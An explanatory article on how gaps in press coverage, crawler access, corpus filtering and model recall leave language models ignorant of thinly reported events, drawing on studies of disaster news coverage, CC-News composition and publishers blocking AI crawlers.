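# How language models inherit gaps from what the press never covered

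## What does it mean for a language model to inherit a gap from the press?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of what it can state about the world from written text. Journalists write much of the text about recent events, and they decide which events to cover. When journalists don't report a flood or a local election, a model may have nothing to learn from, and a user who asks about it gets an empty answer or a guess. This is how a model can inherit a gap from the press. Information can also be lost between publication and the model's answer, so a bad answer alone doesn't show where the loss happened.

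### How text becomes knowledge

A language model starts out as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold no information about anything. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model through an enormous amount of text, called the pretraining corpus, most of which is web pages. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. The model learns facts as a by-product of this process, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, if many pages state that a certain river burst its banks in a certain town, training adjusts the weights so that the town's name becomes likely after a mention of the river, because this improves the model's predictions.

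Developers publish only outlines of what their training data contains. Anthropic, for example, describes the data for its model Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated). The company removes duplicates and filters the data.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave BART, a model with 400 million parameters, the words "The Sun" as the start of a sentence. With no documents to consult, BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, so the title must have been in its weights. Researchers call this closed-book answering, and they call it open-book when the model can consult documents.

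Retrieval is the step that opens the book. A search component fetches documents that seem relevant to a question, from the web or from a private collection, and the model writes its answer with those documents as additional input. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, had a retriever pick the passages closest to each question, and combined them roughly like this:

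P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

The sum runs over the few passages that the retriever ranks highest. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their best system answered 44.5 percent correctly, compared with 36.6 percent for the best closed-book model they tested it against. Those scores are old for this field, but the division of labour between model and retriever has lasted. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, still presents retrieval as the solution to a model's weights staying fixed after training while the world changes.

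Every term on the right-hand side of the formula needs a document. If nobody has written about a flood, the retriever returns the closest match it can find, perhaps a document about a different flood in the same region. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8 percent of the Natural Questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Weights and indirect clues can therefore make up for a failed search, but only if some text contained the fact or enough to infer it. The same limit applies to newer designs that turn the results of past searches into lasting memory, because that memory can hold only what a search has already found. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) proposes one such design.

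### The chain from event to answer

Six things have to happen before a model can use its weights to tell a user about an event. The event takes place, and someone reports it. The report is online where a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) can reach it. The page passes the developer's quality filters, the automatic rules and classifiers that decide which crawled pages enter the corpus. The model encodes the fact, meaning that training stores it in the weights. Finally, the model recalls the fact when someone asks.

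News outlets inevitably leave events out, because the world produces too many for any outlet to cover them all (Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer, 2019, *Selection Bias in News Coverage*). Money, editorial guidelines, political sympathies and the patchy information that reaches journalists all shape what an outlet covers. These choices also follow patterns, since the three researchers could predict which events an outlet would cover.

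In a made-up example, one river floods the city of Halvern, another floods the rural district of Toreki, and each flood kills 40 people. Reporters reach Halvern within hours, and 3,000 articles and other documents about the flood appear over the following weeks. No reporter goes to Toreki. A relief agency working nearby adds one row to a table of emergencies on its website, giving the date, the district, and the toll of 40 dead and 6,000 displaced.

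| Stage | Halvern | Toreki |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 40 |
| Documents that mention the flood | 3,000 | 1 |
| Documents online and open to crawlers | 2,000 | 1 |
| Documents left after filtering and removal of duplicates | 500 | 1 or 0 |
| Likely closed-book answer | Date, cause and death toll | No answer, or a guess |

The second row shows a coverage asymmetry, meaning unequal reporting on events of comparable importance. Halvern then loses five of every six documents to paywalls and the removal of near-identical copies of the same agency story, with little effect. Toreki has so little coverage that any loss matters. Suppose each document has a one-in-six chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* documents reaches the corpus is then 1 − (5/6)ⁿ, which is 17 percent for one document, 84 percent for ten, and almost 100 percent for 3,000.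 A process that treats every page alike can therefore remove every document about the thinly covered event while keeping many about the other.

Real filters do not treat every page alike. They tend to keep or reject copies of one story together, and a classifier that favours fluent prose may well reject a page that contains only a table. Even if the Toreki row gets into the corpus, one line of text gives a model little to learn from.

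### Four kinds of gap

Small changes to the Toreki story produce four different gaps, and each of them needs a different repair.

If the relief agency had never made its table, nothing about the flood would exist in writing. This would be a reporting gap, and a larger model, a looser filter or a better search engine could not fill it. Somebody would have to make a record, whether a reporter, a survey team, or the compilers of an event register (a list of events for research or official use, such as ACLED for armed conflict or EM-DAT for disasters). This is the only gap that strictly consists of what the press never covered. The original story is a borderline case, because the press missed Toreki entirely and everything a model could learn about the flood comes from a row that an aid worker typed for other purposes.

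Now suppose a local paper did cover the flood, but only in print, or a village radio station reported it in a language with very little text online. This is an access gap, because the journalism exists but the crawler can reach little or none of it. Scanning, transcribing, translating and publishing it would help, but sending more reporters to Toreki would not.

A corpus gap occurs when a report is online but missing from the developer's training data. In a disclosure about the training data of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawler respects, "where appropriate", robots.txt, the file that website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and that it also respects paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs. A newspaper that locks its archive therefore keeps even excellent reporting out of that crawl. Quality filters remove other pages that the crawler could reach.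 Licensing deals and better filters are the obvious remedies. Retrieval can sometimes help too, because a search tool may find a page that a filter removed, but a paywall that stops the crawler may well stop the search tool.

A similar gap appears for events that happen after a model's training data was collected. Anthropic gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the period in which its crawler collected data, so a flood in August 2026 falls outside it no matter how many reporters covered it. This gap comes from the data being out of date and has little to do with the press. Web search fills it fairly easily when the event drew coverage.

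In a learning gap, the text is in the corpus but the model still cannot produce the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that were never encoded in the model's weights (the empty shelves) from facts that were encoded but that the model fails to recall when asked (the lost keys). The paper's tests rely only on the model's answers. To check encoding, they show the model the original passage up to the word just before the fact and see whether it can supply the fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either task in more than half of the gradable attempts. To count as known, the fact must also come out in more than half of the attempts on each of four ordinary questions, two of which ask for it in reverse. For example, a direct question might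 ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first gig there.

The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not state directly. The recall standard is strict, since a model fails a fact if it misses any one of four phrasings, but the practical lesson seems sound. More data or larger models help when a model never encoded a fact, while facts it encoded but cannot recall call for changes in later training or more computation when answering.

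The 95 to 98 percent figure covers only the encoding stage, and only for facts that had already passed the earlier stages, so it isn't good news for Toreki. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia, so each had already been written up, published openly, and placed on a site that developers are likely to favour when they build a corpus.

A user cannot tell these gaps apart. Calderon and colleagues point out that failures of encoding and recall look identical on any test that only marks answers right or wrong, and the same is true of failures anywhere in the chain from reporting to recall. A model that cannot answer a question about Toreki would fail in the same way if nobody had written about the flood, if a filter had dropped the table, or if the row were in the weights but the question had failed to elicit it. So a claim that a model inherited its ignorance from the press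 needs evidence about the reporting and the corpus as well as about the model.

### Omission and slant

Omission is the absence of information about something that happened or exists, while slant is information selected or worded to favour one side. The Toreki flood is an omission in the news because no article mentions it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives a real example of slant, a conservative German newspaper's report of a poll about the political leanings of the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper gave the 22 percent of respondents who considered ARD left-wing their own subheadline. The percentages in the article did not add up to 100, and the article never mentioned the missing share.

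That newspaper left something out too, and research on media bias often calls such cases "omission". *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) uses "omission bias" for leaving words out of a sentence, and *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines the omission of relevant facts as leaving out facts that a reader needs to judge an article's central claim fairly. Both definitions assume that an article was written. The Toreki case is closer to gatekeeping, one of three types of bias that D'Alessio and Allen proposed after reviewing 59 quantitative studies of partisan bias in coverage of presidential elections. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) summarises gatekeeping as the choice of which stories to run, coverage bias as a lopsided amount of space or airtime, and statement bias as the journalist's own opinion in the reporting.

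Gatekeeping by one newspaper rarely matters to a model, because the corpus will usually contain other papers that made a different choice. A gap forms only when nearly all of them make the same choice. Slant also leaves traces that a gap does not. A reader of the ARD article could add up the percentages and see that something was missing, whereas the absence of an article on Toreki gives readers nothing to check.

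### How many people ask

Only a minority of people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing fast. In Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), based on a survey of 5,166 US adults in late August, 15 percent said they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and 65 percent said they never do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people globally use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent, and only 1 percent call them their main source. Much of that growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The report draws on an online survey that, according to the University of Oxford, reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

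Considering only questions about news is probably too narrow. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Felix Simon, 2026) reports a survey in nine countries in which 38 percent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, and 57 percent had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in search results. Researchers at CNTI, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, point out that the line between news and information is blurry, since people who look for "information" are often asking about things they would once have looked up in the news. A question about whether a road in Toreki is passable could count as either.

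Simon found that 75 percent of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Checking is less common. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, while 9 percent used chatbots for news at all. Clicking through is also far more likely to expose a misquotation than a missing event. These figures don't separate local questions from others, and a missing report is likely to do the most harm on local questions because few people besides a local reporter would have written the answer down.

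## Which events, places and people does the press leave out?

To measure what the press left out, a researcher needs a list of events from a source other than the news. The researcher can then count the articles about each event, including events with none. Newspaper archives alone can't reveal these omissions because they contain only the stories that journalists wrote. A researcher who searched every archive for floods would find thousands of articles about Halvern and no reason to ask about Toreki.

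### Lists of what happened

Event registers come closest to such a list. A research centre in Belgium maintains one for disasters, called EM-DAT. According to *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007), a disaster qualifies if sources report at least ten people killed or at least 100 affected, a government declares a state of emergency, or someone calls for international help. The imaginary Toreki flood, with 40 dead and 6,000 displaced, would easily meet these criteria, but EM-DAT's staff would record it only if they came across the relief agency's table.

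Many registers also depend on the press. EM-DAT's compilers prefer figures from the United Nations and national governments, but they also use the news agency AFP. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* that the Global Terrorism Database draws on open media sources. An attack that no outlet reported therefore has little chance of entering the database. Shaver, Robbins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Major International Issues Undercovered By the News Media* that several widely used datasets of political violence come from news reports, which systematically undercount some kinds of violence. The US Geological Survey's list of earthquakes doesn't have this problem, because seismometers detect quakes whether or not the press covers them.

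A register of events compiled from news reports makes press coverage look more complete than it was, because events that nobody reported are missing from the register too. Researchers who use such a register probably underestimate the gaps in coverage.

### News values

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) is the classic account of why some events become news. It describes twelve factors that make an event newsworthy, which later writers call news values. They include an event's size, how unexpected and how negative it is, whether it involves powerful nations or people, and whether it unfolds quickly enough to suit a daily paper. Galtung and Ruge proposed that an event is more likely to become news the more factors it satisfies, that strength on one factor makes up for weakness on others, and that an event satisfying very few will not become news. By these standards, a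 drought is less likely to become news than an earthquake, because it kills slowly and has no obvious first day.

Galtung and Ruge compared their theory with reports in four Norwegian newspapers on crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and found most of the data consistent with it. But all three crises had made the news. *International News*, a later article in the same journal, objected that most tests of the theory neglect data from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove. The missing data is a serious problem for a claim about omission, because testing how likely an event is to become news requires a count of the events that were not reported.

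### Disasters on American television

Eisensee and Strömberg took 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 from the EM-DAT disaster database and looked for each one in an archive of the main American networks' evening news broadcasts. They counted a disaster as covered if a headline or summary from two days before the event to 40 days after it named both the country and the type of disaster. The networks covered about one disaster in ten. They reported a third of the earthquakes but 9 percent of the floods, 4 percent of the droughts and 2 percent of the epidemics.

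Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many more people had to die in one region than in another for two disasters to be equally likely to get coverage, if they were of the same type, affected the same number of people and happened in the same year and month.

| Region | Share of disasters on the network news | Deaths needed for equal coverage (Europe = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 18% | 1 |
| South and Central America | 18% | 3 |
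| Asia | 13% | 43 |
| Africa | 4% | 45 |
| Pacific | 3% | 91 |

These ratios come from a regression in which the probability of coverage rises with the logarithm of the death toll. If *d* is the difference in that probability between two regions for otherwise similar disasters, and *β* is the effect of one unit of log deaths, then

deaths needed in region A ÷ deaths needed in region B = exp(*d* / *β*)

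For Europe and Africa *d* is 0.21, and a ratio of 45 implies a *β* of about 0.055. Because the formula is exponential, a small error in *d* changes the ratio a lot. The standard error on the African estimate is 0.04, and moving *d* by that much in either direction, with *β* unchanged, would change the ratio to roughly 20 or 90. The evidence that the networks neglected African disasters is good, but the ratio of 45 is only a rough guide, as is the similar figure of 40 that the paper's introduction gives for a comparison with Eastern Europe.

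The regional figures don't show whether the networks had good reasons for their choices, because editors may have known things about a disaster's seriousness that EM-DAT does not record. Eisensee and Strömberg addressed this by looking at how competing news affected coverage. The timing of the Olympic Games doesn't affect how much harm a foreign flood does, so if disasters during the Games get less airtime, their seriousness can't be the reason. They also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes broadcasts gave to their top three stories. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those stories took up an average of 16 and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else.

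A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to reach the network news, compared with an average chance of around 10 percent. It was also about 6 points less likely to receive American government relief. Two storms in India illustrate the pattern. The first killed 250 people when little else was happening. The networks covered it, and the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, the second killed 278 people on the day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the second storm, and its victims received no American government relief.

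Eisensee and Strömberg found the same effect on relief after dropping the four most politically charged summer Games, which is evidence against the objection that the Olympics distract officials as well as broadcasters. They also point out that a slow news day gives officials no reason to care more about a foreign flood. For disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, they estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Across all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points.

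Because of the link to relief, a disaster that missed the news may also have left fewer other written records. Relief work often involves collecting data, and the American aid agency was one of the main sources of disaster figures. EM-DAT had no death toll for 29 percent of the disasters in the sample. None of these studies measured this effect directly.

### Matching 470 events to 42 million articles

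Eisensee and Strömberg identified coverage by matching keywords. This method can overstate what the press left out, because an article the search misses looks the same as one that was never written. When Cai and colleagues adapted the method to search the titles and opening sentences of English-language articles online, it missed an average of 22 percent of the relevant articles, and far more for some events.

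Their own method starts with an event's type, country and starting date, which they call its "fingerprint", for example a storm in India on 20 May 2020. A first filter keeps every article from within seven days of that date that contains a word for the type of event, such as "cyclone", and a word for the place, such as "Kolkata". The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then reads the title and first three sentences of each remaining article and answers whether the text discusses a recent storm in India. As a check, human annotators labelled 6,468 pairs of events and articles. In English, the method found 95 percent of the relevant articles that had passed the first filter, and 93 percent of its matches were correct.

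Cai and colleagues applied this to about 42 million articles from the first six months of 2020, taken from Media Cloud, a large archive of online news. Their list of 470 events contained 188 natural disasters, from EM-DAT and the US Geological Survey, and 282 attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. The method matched 27,441 articles to these events.

| | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
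| Articles searched | 31 million | 8.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Articles that passed the keyword filter | 82,268 | 61,460 | 8,571 |
| Articles matched to an event | 18,658 | 7,506 | 1,277 |
| Median articles per event | 13 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Most articles for one event | 2,405 | 1,000 | 167 |

A median of zero means at least half of the events had no matching article in French. This is partly because the French collection is a tenth the size of the English one. A model could still have learned about many of these events from English. But even in English, the typical event had 13 articles, while the best-covered one had more than 2,000. Death tolls alone don't explain the differences in coverage. Cyclone Amphan killed 90 people in India and drew 2,723 articles across the three languages, while the eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and drew 2,617.

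The zeros are somewhat uncertain because the researchers mostly checked accuracy on events with at least 30 candidate articles and five matches. That check provides little evidence of accuracy for events that the press barely covered. However, the list includes only attacks that caused more than ten casualties or were among the three worst in their country, and smaller attacks probably had even less coverage.

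Cai and colleagues then tested which characteristics of disasters and countries predicted coverage. The number of deaths mattered most. In American news, disasters in countries with a high GDP received more articles, and a location in Africa or Europe made no significant difference once the regression included national income. A disaster in Nigeria needed ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same American coverage, and a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many. Cai and colleagues conclude that GDP, rather than geography, explains the low coverage of African disasters.

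This conflicts with the older result less than it seems to. Eisensee and Strömberg's regional comparison did not control for income, so much of the lower coverage they found for Africa may have been due to poverty. If income is the cause, poor countries in Asia and Latin America are at similar risk of being overlooked, and rich African countries are not. The newer evidence is hardly conclusive, though, because the American analysis covers only 128 countries and six months. Most of the world's poorest countries are also in Africa, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations with a regression.

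Those six months also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that another period might give different results, but they are somewhat reassured that theirs resemble those of earlier studies. If big stories crowd out other news, as Eisensee and Strömberg found, a story as large as the pandemic must have crowded out many others, and the medians for an ordinary year would be higher.

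### Distance, ties and the kind of disaster

A larger study supports the finding about disaster types. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, combined 3,769 disasters from EM-DAT with 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much more often foreign media mentioned a country in the three days after a disaster there. Mentions rose by 7.4 percent after earthquakes, 2.9 percent after transport and other technological accidents, and 2.1 percent after wildfires, but there was no robust increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Because the measure counts every article that mentions the country, including those about politics or football, it could miss a few flood stories, but it does show that floods rarely change how much the foreign press writes about a country.

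Coverage also depends on the country where a news outlet is based. Fetzer and Garg used their model to predict coverage of imaginary storms. They estimated that a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh would raise German coverage about as much as one killing 43 people in Italy, while in Indian media a storm killing 45 people in Bangladesh would match one killing 100 in Italy. Social connections between two countries strengthened the effect of deaths on coverage, while trade, colonial history and shared language did much less. Cai and colleagues likewise found that trade did not significantly predict coverage of disasters, although it strongly predicted coverage of terrorist attacks.

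Disaster type, deaths and duration explained about 12 percent of the variation in Fetzer and Garg's estimates, and adding the ties between countries raised this to only 19 percent. Some of the rest is surely measurement noise, and some depends on what else happened to be in the news.

German reports of landslides abroad are a useful test because researchers could compare them with something other than a disaster register. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) collected 54,806 articles from 2000 to 2024 and grouped them into 4,567 "news events", each a run of days on which German newspapers wrote about landslides in one country. They compared these events with the EM-DAT disaster register and with a World Bank hazard model, which uses no news reports to estimate how often landslides occur in each country.

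Europe accounted for 36 percent of the landslides in the news, but under 8 percent of those in EM-DAT and about 8 percent of those that the hazard model predicts. Asia accounted for 32 percent of the landslides in the news, compared with 53 percent in EM-DAT and 58 percent in the model. Austria had more landslides in the news than China. Proximity explains part of this, since German papers report small landslides that block Alpine roads but fall below EM-DAT's threshold. However, the hazard model should include small landslides, and its share for Europe is nearly the same as EM-DAT's.

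Africa accounts for 6 percent of the landslides in the news, less than its 9 percent share in EM-DAT but more than its 4 percent share in the hazard model. Madureira and colleagues can show that German newspapers over-report landslides in neighbouring countries, but whether the newspapers under-report African landslides depends on which baseline is used.

Shaver and colleagues searched 87 major news outlets and found about 32,000 articles mentioning the war in Gaza in its first six months, and about 3,400 mentioning the war in Sudan over almost a year. That is 0.92 articles per death in the Gaza war and 0.23 per death in the Sudan war. Both figures depend on official death counts, and an undercount in Sudan would make the real gap wider.

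### Places without reporters

There are registers of earthquakes and wars, but nobody keeps a complete list of planning decisions, council votes and school closures, so researchers studying local news often count reporters instead. Baker (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Where Local Journalists Aren’t*, matched a database of American data centres against the 2026 Local Journalist Index and found that half of the projects are going to communities with too few reporters to scrutinise their costs and benefits. The article was published by Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support for local journalism and so has an interest in the result.

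A shortage of reporters is weaker evidence of a gap in coverage than a missing article. National outlets may well cover a large data centre, and permits and company announcements also provide text about it. Smaller matters in the same communities, such as a dispute about a water bill, probably have no such coverage or documents.

Gaps in international news also come partly from where papers station their staff. Shaver and colleagues interviewed editors and correspondents, and a *New York Times* writer told them that the paper had only three bureaus in Africa. It had many in Europe, largely because American papers opened bureaus there after the Second World War. Bureaus are hard to move because closing one means dismissing local staff who may have worked there for 25 years, and correspondents with children prefer some cities to others. An editor at another publication said that Latin America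 became a gap in its coverage after a colleague who knew the region left. Besides the interviews, Shaver and colleagues cite statistical evidence that having a bureau in a country substantially increases coverage of it, so a bureau that has stayed in one place for decades will have shaped decades of text.

Reporters also face high costs, danger and, in some countries, state censorship. Yemen, Haiti and Syria are much harder to enter than Ukraine, according to the journalists interviewed.

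### Groups that fall between beats

The large studies of disasters provide little evidence about how coverage differs between groups of people. Cai and colleagues' fingerprint records an event's type, country and date, and Madureira and colleagues located landslides only by country. Neither study can show whether a flood in a minority region gets less attention than one in the capital, because that would require a record of who the victims were.

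Shaver and colleagues instead looked for neglected subjects by interviewing more than 200 people at UN agencies, charities, embassies and think tanks. They asked each person for a major issue in their own field that the media largely ignored, and nearly all could name one. The answers included the abuse of older people, the loss of Indigenous languages, and the effect on girls' schooling when they cannot afford menstrual products. For the issues they went on to study, the researchers searched tens of millions of articles and confirmed that the press covered them less than comparable subjects. The list is still a weaker measure than a count of earthquakes, because it depends on what specialists consider important, and they tend to think their own subject deserves more space.

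The interviews help explain how a group can disappear from the news. A media officer at the UN Population Fund found it hard to interest journalists in the sexual abuse of disabled people, and thought stigma was part of the reason. The officer said that women with disabilities are up to ten times more likely to experience gender violence. Staff at the World Diabetes Foundation said that health reporters write about diabetes and foreign correspondents write about war, so almost nobody writes about diabetics in a war zone. An expert on persecuted minorities said that Armenians in northern Syria suffered much as the Yazidis did, but that their story was harder to cover because readers would first have to learn why Armenians lived there.

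Gaps of this kind are easy to miss, because a search for "diabetes" or for "Syria" returns plenty of articles even when coverage of diabetes in Syria is missing.

Cai and colleagues cite research showing that American media focus disproportionately on terrorist attacks by Muslims, which leaves a smaller share of the coverage for attacks by other people.

### Do editors just follow their readers?

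Editors can defend these omissions by saying that they publish what people want to read. If readers don't care about landslides in Tajikistan, an outlet that covers them will lose money.

Shaver and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment. They told 5,383 US residents to catch up on the day's news before the survey began, then showed them three article previews side by side. One was about a neglected issue, such as elder abuse worldwide or refugees who have been displaced for years. The other two closely followed real headline stories, including a lawsuit between Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Each person chose one preview from each of three different sets.

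If topic made no difference, people would have picked the neglected issue a third of the time. US residents picked it 28.7 percent of the time and the average headline story 35.7 percent of the time, so neglected issues were about a fifth less popular. A second group of 1,347 international relations professors, current and former officials and think-tank staff picked the neglected issue 36.6 percent of the time, though their alternatives were all international stories. Rewriting the previews in eleven different ways barely changed the results.

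Results this close to a third could also come from people clicking at random. The researchers excluded US residents who failed attention checks and asked a quarter of the US group to explain their choices. Those who gave sensible reasons chose in much the same way. Some headline stories also drew 27 percent of choices while others drew 50 percent, a difference that random clicking would not produce.

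The experiment is good evidence that readers have some interest in these subjects, but weaker evidence about what an outlet would earn by covering them. People had to choose one of three previews and could not skip them all, and the experiment did not measure how long they would have read or whether they would have paid. It also did not account for the cost of reporting. Rewriting a story about a celebrity lawsuit takes an afternoon at a desk, while a report on displaced families may take weeks of travel, so an editor could reasonably drop the second story even if both would attract the same number of readers.

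## How much of what is reported reaches the training data?

Paywalls, rules against crawlers and quality filters can all keep a published story out of a model's training data. Researchers can measure some of these losses in open corpora, collections of training text that anyone can download. News makes up only a few percent of the text in these corpora, and they leave out far more of the reporting from some kinds of outlet than from others.

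### What the crawler reaches

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. It omits every page that requires a login, and therefore much of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Its crawler works outwards from a list of starting addresses that dates from 2008, and the result favours wikis, news sites and blogs, mostly in English (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). A village newspaper that few other sites link to is probably harder for the crawler to find than a national one.

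Since 2016 Common Crawl has also run a separate news collection called CC-News. Its crawler finds articles through feeds and sitemaps, the machine-readable lists of pages that many news sites maintain, so it misses outlets that have no website. Nobody has measured how much journalism this excludes, because that would require a complete list of the world's news outlets.

*Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares CC-News, Common Crawl's news collection, with GDELT, a database that monitors news in over 100 languages. For the first half of 2023, the two were similar in size, at 104 million and 96 million articles, but CC-News drew on 27,032 web domains and GDELT on 63,325. Only 7.3 percent of GDELT's domains also appeared in CC-News. The real overlap is probably larger, because in the paper's lists of the biggest sites, several CC-News addresses begin with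 "www." and no GDELT address does, so a simple comparison could have counted one site as two. CC-News also contains many pages that aren't news, including 92,000 from the shoe company Nike.

### Ten years of news in one archive

Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) give the fullest account of CC-News in *Infini-News*. They extracted the text of 1.357 billion articles, collected between August 2016 and April 2026, from 180 terabytes of raw web pages and built indexes that can find any phrase in that text. They also labelled the language of nearly every article and, where they could, the country where its outlet is based.

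| Outlet's country | Share of articles | Language | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.2% | English | 37.5% |
| Germany | 5.5% | Spanish | 10.0% |
| Italy | 4.5% | Russian | 6.5% |
| France | 4.1% | German | 6.3% |
| India | 3.9% | Italian | 5.2% |
| United Kingdom | 3.7% | French | 4.0% |
| Russia | 3.5% | Turkish | 3.3% |
| Spain | 2.9% | Arabic | 2.4% |
| Türkiye | 2.9% | Portuguese | 2.0% |
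| Argentina | 1.8% | Hindi | 1.5% |

No African country is among the 15 largest. The country labels describe outlets, so an article about Sudan in an American outlet counts as American. Lazzaroni and colleagues could not assign a country to 16.6 percent of the articles, mostly from sites with generic addresses such as .com and no entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Small outlets are more likely than famous ones to lack an entry, so the table may undercount articles from countries where many newspapers are small.

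Article counts look more uneven when compared with numbers of speakers. Hindi has 20.1 million articles for hundreds of millions of speakers, while Greek has 18.5 million for about 13 million. Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in and around Nigeria, has about 42,000 articles, or some 355 a month. Counts for languages with few articles are rough, since one program labelled 8,035 articles as Javanese and another labelled 49,112.

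The archive is large but incomplete. It has no paywalled articles, and in an average month the crawler collected from about 16,800 sites, an eighth of the 133,565 that appear over the ten years. Established outlets are fairly well represented. Lazzaroni and colleagues looked for 172 publishers from a hand-picked list and found 154.

The archive's monthly volume peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and fell noticeably from about the middle of 2023. Around then, many publishers began blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Lazzaroni and colleagues don't claim that this caused the fall, because they did not compare each site's rules with its article count, but they warn that from late 2023 onwards the archive may underrepresent publishers that block CCBot.

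### Publishers that opt out

Publishers usually refuse crawlers through the robots.txt file at the root of their website. Each set of rules names a crawler in a "User-agent" line and then lists the parts of the site that it may or may not visit. Further lines can set a minimum delay between requests or give the location of a sitemap. These two lines ask GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, to keep out of the whole site:

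```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Some publishers go further and have their servers refuse any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) found that 16.9 percent of reputable news sites refused both of the Anthropic crawlers they imitated.

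Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. GPTBot was blocked by 10.6 percent of these sites and by 25.2 percent of the top thousand. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy and political leaning of the media, 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot, with very large differences between outlets.

| Rating of the outlet | Share that block GPTBot |
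|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked the rules for 63 AI crawlers on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. In Internet Archive copies of the files, the reputable share rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025.

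The two studies agree, but they are not independent, since both take their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. That organisation concentrates on English-language outlets, so neither study shows much about newspapers in Hindi or Swahili.

Some publishers that block AI crawlers may later unblock them. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75 percent of 30 leading newspaper publishers blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. They also found that visits to these publishers' sites fell by about 7 percent in the six weeks after blocking, relative to publishers that had not blocked. Some unblocked the crawlers in 2024.

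Opt-outs have probably changed the mix of remaining sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a widely used open corpus of cleaned English text from Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent, presumably counting only sites whose audience the researchers could classify. They don't claim that blocking caused either change.

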